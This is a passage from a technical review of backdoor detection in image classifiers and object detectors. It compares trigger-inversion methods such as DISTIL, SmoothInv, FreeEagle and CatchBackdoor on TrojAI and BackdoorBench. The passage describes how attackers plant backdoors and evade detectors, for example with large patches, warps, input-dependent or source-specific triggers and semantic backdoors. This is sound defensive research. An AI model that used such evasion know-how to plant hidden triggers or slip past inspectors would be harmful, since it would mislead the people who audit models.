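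Since every class gets the same ε, the size of the perturbation can't identify the target class. Sun and Kolter instead add the perturbation to other clean images, much as GangSweep does, and look for a class whose perturbation works on most of them. This identified the target class in all four networks, provided that ε was neither too small nor too large. The check needs more than the single image mentioned in the paper's title, but the search may not need a real photograph. On the network with the 9-pixel trigger, patterns found from plain white and plain black starting images worked every time, while those from two photographs with busy backgrounds worked 82% and 75% of the time.

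An attacker can train a network to ignore the trigger when noise covers the image. Sun and Kolter tried this with the 9-pixel pattern, and SmoothInv's patterns still worked on 88.8% of images. But Sun and Kolter tested only patch triggers, did not test clean networks, and left detection to later work.

### Steering the generator with the suspect model

In SmoothInv the search still adjusts pixels. Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, let the diffusion model draw the trigger. They use GLIDE, an OpenAI model trained on about 64 million images, and run it for 50 denoising steps. For a source class s and a target class t, the method works as follows:

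1. Start from an image of pure random noise.
2. At each step, let the diffusion model propose a slightly cleaner image.
3. Shift that image in the direction that makes the suspect model favour t over s, and add some uniform random noise.
4. After the last step, accept the image as a candidate trigger if the suspect model gives t a probability of at least 0.95. Otherwise start again, up to five times.

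If μ is the diffusion model's proposal and Σ its variance at that step, the centre of the distribution for the next image is

μ + Σ · ∇[log f(t | x) − log f(s | x)] + λ · η

where f gives the suspect model's probabilities, η is the uniform noise and λ sets its strength. The difference between the two logarithms equals the difference between the two classes' logits, because the term that turns logits into probabilities is the same for both and cancels out. The guidance therefore ignores all other classes. An image that gives t a probability of 0.02 and s a probability of 0.001 looks good by this measure, even if the model is nearly certain of a third class. The test at the end removes such images.

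The added noise has the same purpose as in SmoothInv, but its strength is unclear. The formula above uses values between 0 and λ, but the pseudo-code in the supplement to *DISTIL* also multiplies them by the step number, which counts down from 50 to 1. The pseudo-code accepts candidates at 0.9 instead of 0.95.

Another difficulty is that the suspect model learned from finished pictures but receives mostly noise in the early steps, so its gradients there may be a poor guide.

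### Measuring how well the pattern transfers

The accepted image is the candidate trigger δ. To score it, the inspector adds it to images x' of the source class that played no part in the search:

score = average of f(t | x' + δ) − f(s | x' + δ)

If the suspect network gives stamped stop signs an average probability of 0.90 for "speed limit" and 0.04 for "stop", the score for that pair of classes is the difference, 0.86. If the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.55, the score is −0.25. The network's overall score is the highest over all pairs of classes, and the inspector reports a backdoor if that score exceeds a threshold.

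The formula has no mask and no penalty for changing many pixels, so the pattern's size doesn't matter. It tests whether the pattern can override the features of an object it has never been combined with. This should happen more easily in a network trained to respond to a trigger regardless of the rest of the picture than in a clean one, although clean networks also learn shortcuts.

Huster and Ekwedike used transfer between images as a signal in 2021, but they made each perturbation from a particular image. DISTIL generates its pattern without a source image, so every test of the pattern tests transfer. Huster and Ekwedike's experiments also show why the threshold matters. When they calibrated their detector on one TrojAI round and tested it on another, they got AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.88. Mirzaei and colleagues used TrojAI's training models to help choose DISTIL's settings. With fixed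 values instead, accuracy fell by 2.5 to 7.1 percentage points, depending on the round.

Extra classes add false alarms faster here than in Neural Cleanse's outlier test, because the score is a maximum over pairs of classes. Suppose each pair in a clean network has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others. A network with 10 classes has 90 pairs and a 0.9% chance of a false alarm, while one with 130 classes has 16,770 pairs and an 81% chance. Pairs in a real network aren't independent, but a threshold chosen on small networks may still be too low for large ones.

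### One source class for each target

A faster version tests only one source class for each target. It averages each class's features in the network's penultimate layer and picks as the source the class whose average points in the most different direction from the target's. Mirzaei and colleagues reason that a pattern able to turn the least similar class into the target must be using an especially strong shortcut. With 130 classes, this reduces the number of searches from 16,770 to 130. In TrojAI's round 11, the average time per network fell from 14.4 hours to 0.2 hours.

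The paper describes the shortcut as causing no loss of accuracy, but its figures show a small loss in every round, from 2.3 to 5.6 percentage points. In round 4, each trigger works on only one source class. In a network with 20 classes, a source class picked without knowledge of the attack would match the attacker's about once in 19 tries. With the shortcut, the method still classified 82.3% of that round's networks correctly, so many of its detections probably came from pairs of classes that the attacker had not linked.

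### Results on classifiers

Mirzaei and colleagues compared DISTIL with eleven other methods. They used BackdoorBench, with 11 attacks on each of three datasets, and added 100 clean models because the benchmark supplies only one for each network design. DISTIL's accuracy averaged 88.5%. The averages work out at 81.3% for BTI-DBF, 74.2% for SmoothInv and 58.8% for Neural Cleanse. DISTIL was the most accurate in 25 of the 33 combinations of attack and dataset. BTI-DBF did better than DISTIL on warped triggers in two datasets, and in all three on an attack that leaves all training labels correct.

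Some of the scores for DISTIL's competitors look low. Neural Cleanse reached only 76.4% on BadNets patches in CIFAR-10 networks, whereas Xu, Liu and colleagues had found in their tests of *BAN* that Neural Cleanse correctly classified all 40 of their clean and patch-backdoored networks. The two sets of tests used different networks and perhaps different settings. The differences don't all favour DISTIL, since BTI-DBF scored better on blended triggers here than in the *BAN* tests.

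The TrojAI results are closer. K-Arm searches for triggers in pixels and concentrates its search on the classes that look most promising. TRODO alters images that belong to none of the classes and checks whether the network starts to treat them like images from those classes, without recovering a trigger. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 11 |
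|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISTIL | 83.1 | 82.9 | 79.5 | 78.4 | 84.6 | 80.4 |
| K-Arm | 91.3 | 90.0 | 76.4 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 61.7 |
| TRODO | 86.2 | 85.7 | 78.1 | 77.2 | 82.8 | 61.3 |
| SmoothInv | 78.2 | 75.0 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 62.1 | 59.3 |
| Neural Cleanse | 75.1 | 72.1 | 63.0 | 61.4 | 58.6 | 52.9 |

DISTIL averaged 81.4% accuracy and K-Arm 80.1%. K-Arm was ahead in rounds 0, 1 and 3, and without round 11 its average would have been about two points higher than DISTIL's. The early rounds use polygon triggers that work on every class, which suits a search for a small patch. Round 11 has up to 130 classes and as many as four triggers per network, some of which work only in a certain place or on a certain colour or texture. DISTIL's accuracy barely changed in that round, while every other method's fell to 62% or less.

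All these figures come from Mirzaei and colleagues' own tests. For outside comparison, Reese and colleagues list AUROCs from the TrojAI competition of 0.91 to 0.93 for the best trigger inversion entries in rounds 1 to 4, and 0.86 in round 11. *DISTIL* presents its TrojAI figures as accuracy, but its supplement labels the same figures as AUROC. If the supplement is right, DISTIL was 6 to 14 points behind the best entries; otherwise, the two sets of numbers measure different things. The comparison is also rough because the competing teams developed their detectors for each round separately.

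### What the diffusion model contributes

To find out how much the generator helps, Mirzaei and colleagues replaced parts of DISTIL one at a time. The pixel search in their comparison uses clean images, so it is fairly compared only with the version of DISTIL that also uses them, which computes the gradient on clean source images combined with the developing trigger.

| Search | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 11 |
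|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, with clean images | 74.5 | 73.0 | 65.2 | 64.9 | 60.5 | 57.4 |
| Diffusion, with clean images | 84.5 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 81.8 | 86.0 | 83.9 |
| Diffusion, without clean images | 83.1 | 82.9 | 79.5 | 78.4 | 84.6 | 80.4 |
| Diffusion, without clean images or added noise | 81.9 | 80.5 | 76.3 | 74.4 | 81.6 | 76.9 |

Among runs that used clean images, adding the diffusion model raised DISTIL's accuracy by 10 points in round 0 and 26.5 points in round 11. Clean images added at most 3.5 points, and noise at most 4. In SmoothInv, by contrast, the noise produced the improvement and the diffusion model hindered it. This difference is plausible because SmoothInv's denoiser processes the stamped image before it reaches the suspect model and can erase the trigger, while DISTIL's generator does not alter the stamped image.

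The comparison shows that the diffusion model helps with this objective, but not that searching pixels is worse in general. K-Arm also searches pixels, and it beat the best version of DISTIL in rounds 0, 1 and 3.

The generator's training data also matters. A diffusion model trained on about a million ImageNet pictures scored up to 3.6 points lower than GLIDE. One trained on LSUN, which is mostly photographs of places, scored 3.3 to 8.7 points lower. The 8.7-point loss, in round 1, is about as large as K-Arm's lead in that round, though Mirzaei and colleagues call these changes modest.

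### How much clean data the method needs

DISTIL's title calls it data-free, which is true of its default trigger search. Deciding whether a classifier is backdoored still requires images of each source class, because the score measures how the classifier responds when the inspector adds the trigger to them. The faster version also needs an average feature vector for every class, which normally requires more clean images.

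Detection with even less data predates DISTIL. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) proposed a detector that can start from a picture of pure noise. It changes the picture until the network's neurons respond as strongly as possible, then looks for a response to the trigger among those neurons. An inspector with only unrelated photographs could also use those, as Jindal and colleagues did for CLIP-Inspector. DISTIL's score would then need to change, because it subtracts the probability of each picture's true class.

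### Whether the recovered pattern is the attacker's

If DISTIL finds genuine triggers, the pair of classes with the highest score should contain the attacker's target. On traffic-sign networks it did so only about 72% of the time, compared with 65% for BTI-DBF, 42% for Neural Cleanse and the 2% expected from guessing among 43 classes. DISTIL's rates for individual attacks ranged from 65% to 85%, all multiples of 5%. This suggests that about 20 networks were tested per attack, so differences of 5 or 10 points between methods mean little.

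In more than a quarter of these backdoored networks, the pattern that transferred best led to a class the attacker hadn't chosen. A detector that relied on such a pattern would correctly flag the network as backdoored, but for the wrong reason, and the same kind of pattern could make it flag a clean network.

Repairing the networks gives better evidence that the patterns are relevant. Mirzaei and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 networks on 1% of the clean data, stamped with recovered triggers and correctly labelled. With DISTIL's triggers, the average attack success rate fell to 8.6%, while accuracy on clean images dropped by about two points. The results for BppAttack show that retraining alone doesn't explain the fall in attack success. Patterns from Neural Cleanse, SmoothInv, UNICORN and two other methods left BppAttack's success rate at 81% or more, while DISTIL's patterns cut it to 9.0%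 and BTI-DBF's to 12.4%.

On clean networks, DISTIL produces patterns that the supplement describes as noisy and without coherent structure. A generator limited to photograph-like images would not produce them, so the guidance and the added noise must be able to push it well outside that range. This complicates the account of why DISTIL works, because the generator restricts the search less than it seems to. On clean networks, the transfer test has to reject noise that the generator was supposed to keep out.

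### Object detectors and tighter limits

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels each box. Mirzaei and colleagues adapted DISTIL to these networks by adding a gradient that pushes the boxes towards a corner of the image, and by counting how far they moved in the score. The adapted method was 63.7% accurate on TrojAI's round 10. The best of the eleven other methods reached 54.3%, little better than guessing.

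They did not include ODSCAN, a method built for object detectors. Reese and colleagues report that it had an AUROC of 0.951 in the same round and an average accuracy of 94% on 594 models from two rounds. ODSCAN searches pixels but allows only polygons, and it adjusts their outline as it searches. For these triggers, restricting the search to the shape the attackers used evidently worked much better than favoring natural images in general.

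Such a tight limit fails when the attack changes. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) covers attacks that disrupt an object detector's output for the whole scene, for example by making it miss the objects. Against these attacks, ODSCAN flagged none of the backdoored models, so its accuracy was 50%.

### Triggers that do not look like objects

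*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) shows more directly what a diffusion model can draw. The contest asked entrants to help people identify triggers planted in an ImageNet network, and built on a benchmark of 12 triggers from *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023). One entry, FEUD, from a TrojAI test team, first recovers a rough trigger by gradient descent. It then uses another model to describe the trigger in words, and has a diffusion model redraw it to fit both the rough version and the description.

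Reese and colleagues report what share of 100 participants picked the right trigger from eight options after seeing FEUD's pictures. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Planted trigger | Share who identified it |
|---|---|
| Clownfish patch | 92% |
| Smiling face patch | 82% |
| Green star patch | 45% |
| Strawberry patch | 17% |
| Sandwich in the picture | 88% |
| Fork in the picture | 85% |
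| Doughnut in the picture | 76% |
| Apple in the picture | 3% |
| Jellybean style | 27% |
| Jaguar style | 13% |
| Elephant skin style | 5% |
| Wood grain style | 5% |

FEUD had the second-highest average recognition rate in the competition, and it did well on several triggers that are ordinary objects. On the four style triggers, which give the whole picture a texture, its average rate was exactly what guessing would produce. Most other entrants also did badly on these, and FEUD was designed mainly for patches, so the diffusion model may not be the cause. But the diffusion model does make wrong results misleadingly clear. The jaguar style made the network predict a Vizsla, a breed of dog, and FEUD described the recovered pattern as a dog standing in grass. It had apparently drawn the target class instead of the trigger. For the apple trigger, FEUD described someone holding a blue and green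 object, and participants did worse than chance.

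## Triggers and attacks for which reconstruction fails

Reconstruction fails for style triggers, which leave no patch to recover, and for other kinds of trigger too. The basic search assumes that the trigger is small, that the same change works on every image, that it works on images of every class, and that the attacker stamped something on the training images. Attackers can break any of these assumptions by choosing a different trigger or different images to put it on, without knowing which detector the inspector will use.

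### Large patches

A backdoor trained with a large patch may activate on just a corner of it, in which case the search can return only that corner. Enlarging the patch still makes detection harder, because the recovered trigger tends to grow with it.

Suppose a backdoored ten-class network responds to any quarter of its trigger patch, untargeted classes need triggers of about 62 pixels, and the outlier test flags any trigger below 53 pixels. If the patch is 14 by 14 pixels, a quarter of it is 49 pixels, so the search returns a trigger of about that size and the inspector finds the backdoor. If the patch is 16 by 16, a quarter of it is 64 pixels, which is no smaller than the trigger for a typical untargeted class. The search may then ignore the patch and return ordinary features of the target class.

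Rah and Cho (2025), in *Reliable backdoor attack detection for various size of backdoor triggers*, measured the trigger sizes at which Neural Cleanse stops working. They trained a small MNIST network to classify a 9 as a 0 when the image had a white square in the bottom right corner, and ran 50 tests for each size of square.

| Square | Share of image | Detected by Neural Cleanse | Detected by Rah and Cho's method |
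|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 0.1% | 48 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| 2 × 2 | 0.5% | 49 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 3 × 3 | 1.1% | 49 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| 4 × 4 | 2.0% | 47 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| 8 × 8 | 8.2% | 0 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 16 × 16 | 32.7% | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |

In Rah and Cho's tests, the largest detectable trigger covered somewhere between 2% and 8% of the image, whereas Neural Cleanse's own tests on digits detected squares covering up to 18%. The difference may arise because Rah and Cho searched only for patterns that change 9s, the one digit their trigger works on. Turning 9s into another digit should take a smaller pattern than turning every other digit into it, so the untargeted classes have smaller triggers and a planted trigger stops standing out at a smaller size. Their printed formula for the anomaly index omits the factor of 1.4826, which raises every index and should have made detection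 easier, so a stricter cutoff doesn't explain the difference.

Rah and Cho's method starts from a stamped image of a 9 that the network has misclassified as a 0, and measures how much the image must change for the network to put it in each other class. Because the picture still shows a 9, moving it back to 9 takes unusually little change, whatever the size of the stamped square. This could help a filter that checks images as they arrive, but someone inspecting a network before use has no stamped image to start from. Rah and Cho also do not report a false alarm rate.

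*CatchBackdoor* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested square triggers of up to 22 by 22 pixels with a method that doesn't penalize size. The method starts from a clean image or random noise and picks the few neurons in each layer whose activity most affects the loss. It then changes the input step by step to increase their influence, until it keeps picking the same neurons. It takes the gradient of this chain of neurons with respect to the input as the recovered trigger and adds it to the starting image at half strength. It flags the network if more than 50% of the altered images end up in one class, a share the paper calls the label change rate.

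They used the same rate to judge Neural Cleanse and K-Arm. A dash in the table means that the detector missed the backdoor.

| Square | MNIST: Neural Cleanse | MNIST: K-Arm | MNIST: CatchBackdoor | CIFAR-10: Neural Cleanse | CIFAR-10: K-Arm | CIFAR-10: CatchBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 80.0% | 89.6% | 87.4% | 81.6% | 92.0% | 93.6% |
| 7 × 7 | 63.2% | 74.4% | 78.4% | 74.2% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
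| 10 × 10 | – | 68.0% | 65.2% | – | 78.4% | 80.4% |
| 13 × 13 | – | – | 60.2% | – | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| 18 × 18 | – | – | 57.8% | – | – | 72.8% |
| 22 × 22 | – | – | 56.2% | – | – | 70.2% |

Neural Cleanse failed once the trigger square covered about a tenth of the image. CatchBackdoor still detected a square covering 62% of a digit image, but its rate at that size was close to the 50% threshold. All three detectors did worse as the square grew, so removing the size penalty raises the size limit, but larger triggers are still harder to detect.

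The label change rate measures how often a recovered pattern works, not its size. Neural Cleanse is normally set to reach a rate above 99%, so the rates of 63% to 82% suggest that Jin and colleagues used other settings or tested the patterns on new images. Their table is better evidence of the trend than of the exact limit. In their developers' own tests, DeepInspect and GangSweep both detected patches covering a quarter of a traffic-sign image.

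Most published patch attacks stay near or below these limits. Among the earlier papers that Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) list in *SoK*, those that give a patch size use at most 10% of the image, with one exception at 25%. They also found that trigger size matters more to an attack than the share of training images that carry the trigger. Attackers therefore have a reason to use larger patches even if they aren't thinking about detection. The main drawback is that people are more likely to notice larger patches.

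### Changes that differ from image to image

A search for small patches is more likely to fail when the trigger's pattern varies between pictures than when the same faint pattern covers every picture. In *FREEEAGLE*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues compared six detectors on traffic signs, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and 20 classes from ImageNet. For each attack, they used 30% of the models to set each detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the clean ones, then tested it on the rest. Neural Cleanse, which searches for small patches, found 75% to 100% of the backdoors with patch triggers and 68% to 100% of those with blended triggers, which spread a faint pattern over the whole picture. It found only 13% to 51% when the trigger was a photo filter, which changes each picture differently.

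A blended trigger fits the stamping formula exactly, and the search often finds a fainter or partial version that also works. Many filters don't fit the formula. On MNIST, Fu and colleagues used a negative filter, which turns a brightness of x into 1 − x. If a pixel is 0.2 in one image and 0.9 in another, the filter changes these values to 0.8 and 0.1, so the darker pixel becomes the brighter one. Stamping the same mask and pattern on both images can't reverse which pixel is brighter.

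The L1 norm of the change made by a warped trigger depends heavily on the image. Shifting part of an image by half a pixel changes almost nothing in a clear sky, where neighbouring pixels have nearly the same brightness, but it changes pixels along a sharp edge between black and white by up to half the full range. WaNet also trains the network on images with extra random distortion and correct labels, so the network learns to ignore changes that only roughly resemble the warp. This makes a fixed pattern that imitates the warp on some images even less likely to set off the backdoor.

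Input-dependent triggers cause a different error. Abad and colleagues describe the SSBA attack, in which an encoder network hides a string of text in each image, making a faint change that depends on the image. Suppose instead that each image had its own trigger of 16 opaque pixels that worked only on that image. Each trigger's mask would have an L1 norm of 16, as small as that of an ordinary 4 by 4 patch. But Neural Cleanse searches for one pattern that works on all the images, and the attacker never planted one. The pattern it returns is likely to be about as large as the one for an untargeted class.

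Whole-image generators such as BTI-DBF do not assume a fixed trigger pattern, and they found many of the backdoors that Neural Cleanse missed. Some triggers remain difficult, such as those of DFST, an attack that changes every pixel and whose stamped images are hard to tell from clean ones in feature space. When Jin and colleagues tested DFST on four network designs, Neural Cleanse missed it each time. UNICORN and CatchBackdoor detected it on all four, but with label change rates of only 51% to 63%.

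### Backdoors that depend on the source class

If a trigger works on only one source class, it sends about 11% of the images from non-target classes to the target class in a ten-class network, and 2.4% in a network with 43 classes of traffic sign. To send 99% of them there, Neural Cleanse has to get the rest misclassified without using the backdoor, which takes about as large a change as for any class the attacker did not target.

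TrojAI's organisers trained many models in which the trigger changes the predicted label only for images of certain classes. To do this, they pasted the trigger on images of other classes too and left those labels correct. Some of these triggers also worked only in a certain position or colour, as Reese and colleagues explain, and a search that starts with the wrong position or colour may get little guidance from the gradient.

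The table shows what share of patch backdoors Neural Cleanse and FreeEagle found in the tests by Fu and colleagues.

| Images | Neural Cleanse, all source classes | Neural Cleanse, chosen source classes | FreeEagle, all source classes | FreeEagle, chosen source classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 100% | 21% | 99% | 89% |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 75% | 0% | 99% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 7% | 98% | 71% |
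| MNIST | 83% | 23% | 97% | 78% |

Neural Cleanse was close to useless on source-specific backdoors in CIFAR-10, given that flagging 5% of models at random would find 5% of the backdoors. Xiang and colleagues had seen a similar drop in detection with their car-to-truck attacks.

FreeEagle needs no images and doesn't reconstruct a trigger. It cuts the model at a middle layer and keeps only the later part, B. For each class c, it looks for a list of features h that minimises

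ℓ(c, B(h)) + λ · ‖h‖₂

and so represents the class in an ideal form. It then records the probabilities that B gives to all the other classes. In a network that turns stamped stop signs into speed-limit signs, the later layers have to let the trigger's features outweigh those of a stop sign. Fu and colleagues argue that this leaves the speed-limit class with a slightly raised probability even when no trigger is present.

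For each class, FreeEagle averages the probabilities it gets from the other classes' features. If v is the list of these averages and Q1 and Q3 are its lower and upper quartiles, the score is

M = (max v − Q3) / (Q3 − Q1)

M was 0.96 for a clean CIFAR-10 network and 3.68 for one backdoored network, but only 0.40 for another backdoored network. The last value is low because naturally similar classes, such as cats and dogs, also raise each other's probabilities. If the pair of classes linked by the backdoor is only about as strong, it adds another high value and doesn't stand out. FreeEagle therefore uses the distance of M from 1.0, the usual value for clean networks with colour images, which gives 0.04, 2.68 and 0.60 for the three networks.

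This correction requires knowing what clean networks normally score. When Fu and colleagues used a single threshold for all their models, datasets and attacks, FreeEagle found 65% of the backdoors and Neural Cleanse found 28%. An inspector who doesn't know the type of attack should expect detection rates closer to these than to those in the table. FreeEagle is also much faster, taking 18 minutes on a traffic-sign network where Neural Cleanse took 10 hours.

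A backdoor can also give every class its own target. Gu and colleagues, for example, trained a network to classify each stamped digit as the next one up. The planted trigger then moves only one of the nine other classes into each target class, so all ten recovered triggers are likely to be large and no class stands out. Searching each ordered pair of classes separately should help, because the planted trigger works for only 10 of the 90 pairs and the other 80 still provide a baseline. For 43 traffic signs, this takes 1,806 searches.

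### Ordinary objects as triggers

Some attacks don't use an artificial pattern as the trigger. Fu and colleagues trained some networks to misclassify a sheep only when it stood in a meadow, and others to respond to pictures that joined half of an object from one class to half of one from another. Neural Cleanse found none of these backdoors, while FreeEagle found 62% of the meadow backdoors and 86% of those with joined objects.

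Raj, Pal and Arora (2021), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, tried to recover such objects. They backdoored 50 face recognition networks, each with a different accessory as the trigger, such as green sunglasses, a red hat or a false moustache. Their method has two stages. It begins with an ordinary search for a perturbation v that makes the network recognise everyone as the target person t, minimising

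ℓ(t, f(x + v)) + λ₁ · TV(v) + λ₂ · ‖v‖₁

where TV(v), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours even patches of colour. The result is a rough blob. The method then compares the blob with a catalogue of pictures of real accessories, finds the position and size at which each one fits best, and pastes it there on clean faces. It ranks the accessories by how often they fool the network.

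The catalogue contained accessories similar to the attacker's, but not the same ones. The table shows how often the five highest-ranked objects included one of the right kind and colour, compared with brute force, which pastes every object at many positions and sizes.

| Test | Two-stage search | Same search without total variation | Brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object, catalogue of 50 | 74% | 66% | 56% |
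| One object, catalogue of 151 | 68% | 60% | 38% |
| Two objects needed together | 20% | 10% | 0% |

The two-stage search was more likely to find objects that fooled the network than to find the attacker's own. When the catalogue held 50 objects, 92% of the single objects the search retrieved fooled the network on more than 80% of images. The pairs it retrieved fooled the network on 89% of images on average, although they rarely matched the attacker's pair.

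The method is useful to someone who already knows that a network has a backdoor, but less useful for deciding whether it has one. On 10 clean and 10 backdoored networks, it had an AUROC of 0.817. With a cutoff at an 80% success rate, it detected 94% of backdoored networks but also flagged half of the clean ones. Raj and colleagues interpret these flags as signs of unintended backdoors, which may be right, but a flag still doesn't show that anybody attacked the network.

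The test was also easier than detecting a real attack would be. Raj and colleagues pasted pictures of accessories on aligned photographs of faces, so a hat always appeared in roughly the same place and was in effect still a stamp that the first stage could find. Photographs of people wearing the hat at different angles would give the search a less consistent pattern to find.

### Backdoors with nothing to stamp

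*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) studies semantic backdoors in which the attacker adds a whole group of unrelated pictures to one class. For example, a network might learn to recognise horses and also to label all fruit and vegetables as horses. There is no trigger to apply to a picture of a dog, so reconstruction has no planted trigger to recover.

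Their scenario gives the inspector far more information than usual. A consumer protection authority poses as an ordinary customer and pays a company to train a network. The authority supplies the dataset and knows the training recipe. It has also trained 14 clean and 14 backdoored networks. To compare the company's network with one of these, it runs both on the same images and computes the cosine distance between their logits for each image, which depends on the relative pattern of the class scores and not on their overall size. The distance between the two networks is the standard deviation of these values over all the images. If the company's network is too far from the clean ones, the authority concludes that it has a backdoor.

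Berta and colleagues report Youden's J, which is the share of backdoored networks detected plus the share of clean networks passed, minus 1. Guessing scores about 0, and a perfect detector scores 1. They tested networks with ordinary training and with adversarial training, which uses perturbed images to make a network resist such perturbations. Imagenette is a set of ten ImageNet classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | Imagenette, ordinary | Imagenette, adversarial |
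|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison on test photographs | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Comparison on generated images | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Each score comes from 28 networks. K-Arm's best score, 0.36, means it classified 19 of them correctly, which is barely better than guessing. Berta and colleagues think K-Arm fails because it looks for small triggers, which semantic backdoors don't have.

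The generated images are a form of reconstruction without a trigger. For a training image of class y with features h, the method first looks for new features ĥ that minimise

γ · cos(h, ĥ) − p(y | ĥ)

where p is the probability of class y and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction. The new features should therefore belong to the same class for a different reason. A generator network then produces an image with those features. For a network that had learned to label fruit and vegetables as horses, the generated "horses" looked like fruit.

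That example came from a network with adversarial training, whose gradients tend to bring out recognisable features, as SmoothInv's results also suggested. The generated images are less reliable elsewhere. On a task with 100 faces and ordinary training, comparing networks on generated images gave a J of 0.07, while comparing them on training photographs gave 0.71. The generated images' main advantage came when the company knew about the test and tried to evade it. Informed attackers can also evade ordinary trigger inversion.

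Berta and colleagues planted a different semantic backdoor in each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. SODA, a detector that looks for one class with unusual scores, had a J of 0.14 with ordinary training and 0.21 with adversarial training. Comparing models with reference networks separated all the clean ones from the backdoored ones, because changing every class makes the whole network less like a clean one.

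Berta and colleagues estimate that their method, which relies on reference networks, takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one network, although the authority can reuse the results. The method could also wrongly flag a company that only cut training short. And it can't help someone who has downloaded a network without its training data, as inspectors usually have.

### Results from the TrojAI competition

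The TrojAI competition is the largest blind test of trigger inversion. Reese and colleagues list AUROCs from the early image rounds for entries by three teams, led by Purdue University, the research institute SRI International and Indiana University Bloomington. A dash means they list no score.

| Round | Test models | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | – | – |
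| August 2020 | 144 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 288 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 288 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |

All these entries used trigger inversion on the same models, but the gap between the best and worst reached 0.32, so the choice of search and the way a team turned its results into a verdict evidently mattered a great deal. The teams also reported a probability that each model had a backdoor. The organisers scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% for every model would score 0.69. Purdue scored 0.30 to 0.34 and SRI 0.34 to 0.47, but Indiana scored between 1.35 and 6.19. Indiana's detector ranked the models better than chance, but its probabilities were less useful than answering 50% every time.

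Even the best scores depended on having many models already labelled as clean or backdoored, which most inspectors don't have. The organisers gave the teams about 1,000 per round. SRI's method, TopoTrigger, searches for several different triggers, favouring those that form one connected piece. It then passes their shape, colour and success rate to a classifier trained on the labelled models. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of labelled models.

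Reese and colleagues list heavy computation and the need for careful tuning among the method's limits. In the first object detection round, teams had 10 minutes per model, while Neural Cleanse and several other scanners took an average of 50 hours. K-Arm cut scanning time on image classifiers by 62% to 99% by concentrating on classes whose triggers were small or shrinking quickly. Shrinking speed was informative as well as size. In one backdoored model, the target class's trigger was still larger than many others after several rounds of optimisation and only later became the smallest, so dropping classes with large triggers early would have missed it.

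Trigger inversion can struggle when several triggers share one target class. If each trigger works on every image, finding any one of them is enough for detection. Detection is harder when each trigger works on a different source class, because no single pattern then moves all the images to the target class. A trigger that resembles ordinary patterns in the data also causes problems, because an inspector can't easily tell it from a natural backdoor even after recovering it.

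### Which signals help

The table matches each failure with a signal that has worked in tests or, in the case of separate targets, should work in principle.

| Failure | Assumption it breaks | Signal that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Large patch | The target class needs an unusually small change | The rise in the target's logit (GangSweep) or the label change rate (CatchBackdoor) |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | The trigger covers few pixels | Success rate under a fixed limit on pixel changes (CLIP-Inspector) |
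| Warp or photo filter | One mask and pattern fit every image | Whole-image generation with limits in feature space (FeatureRE, UNICORN) |
| Input-dependent trigger | One change works on every image | Changes outside the features needed for clean images (BTI-DBF with a mask penalty), or noise in the neurons (BAN) |
| Only some source classes | The trigger works on every class | Separate searches for each pair of classes, or probabilities leaking between classes (FreeEagle) |
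| A separate target for each class | Few classes are targets | Comparison of pairs instead of classes |
| Ordinary object | The trigger is an artificial pattern | A search through real objects, with many false alarms |
| Semantic backdoor | There is a trigger to recover | Comparison with reference networks trained on the same data |
| Trigger that resembles ordinary features | Planted patterns differ from natural ones | None that is reliable; testing the pattern on a second network can help |
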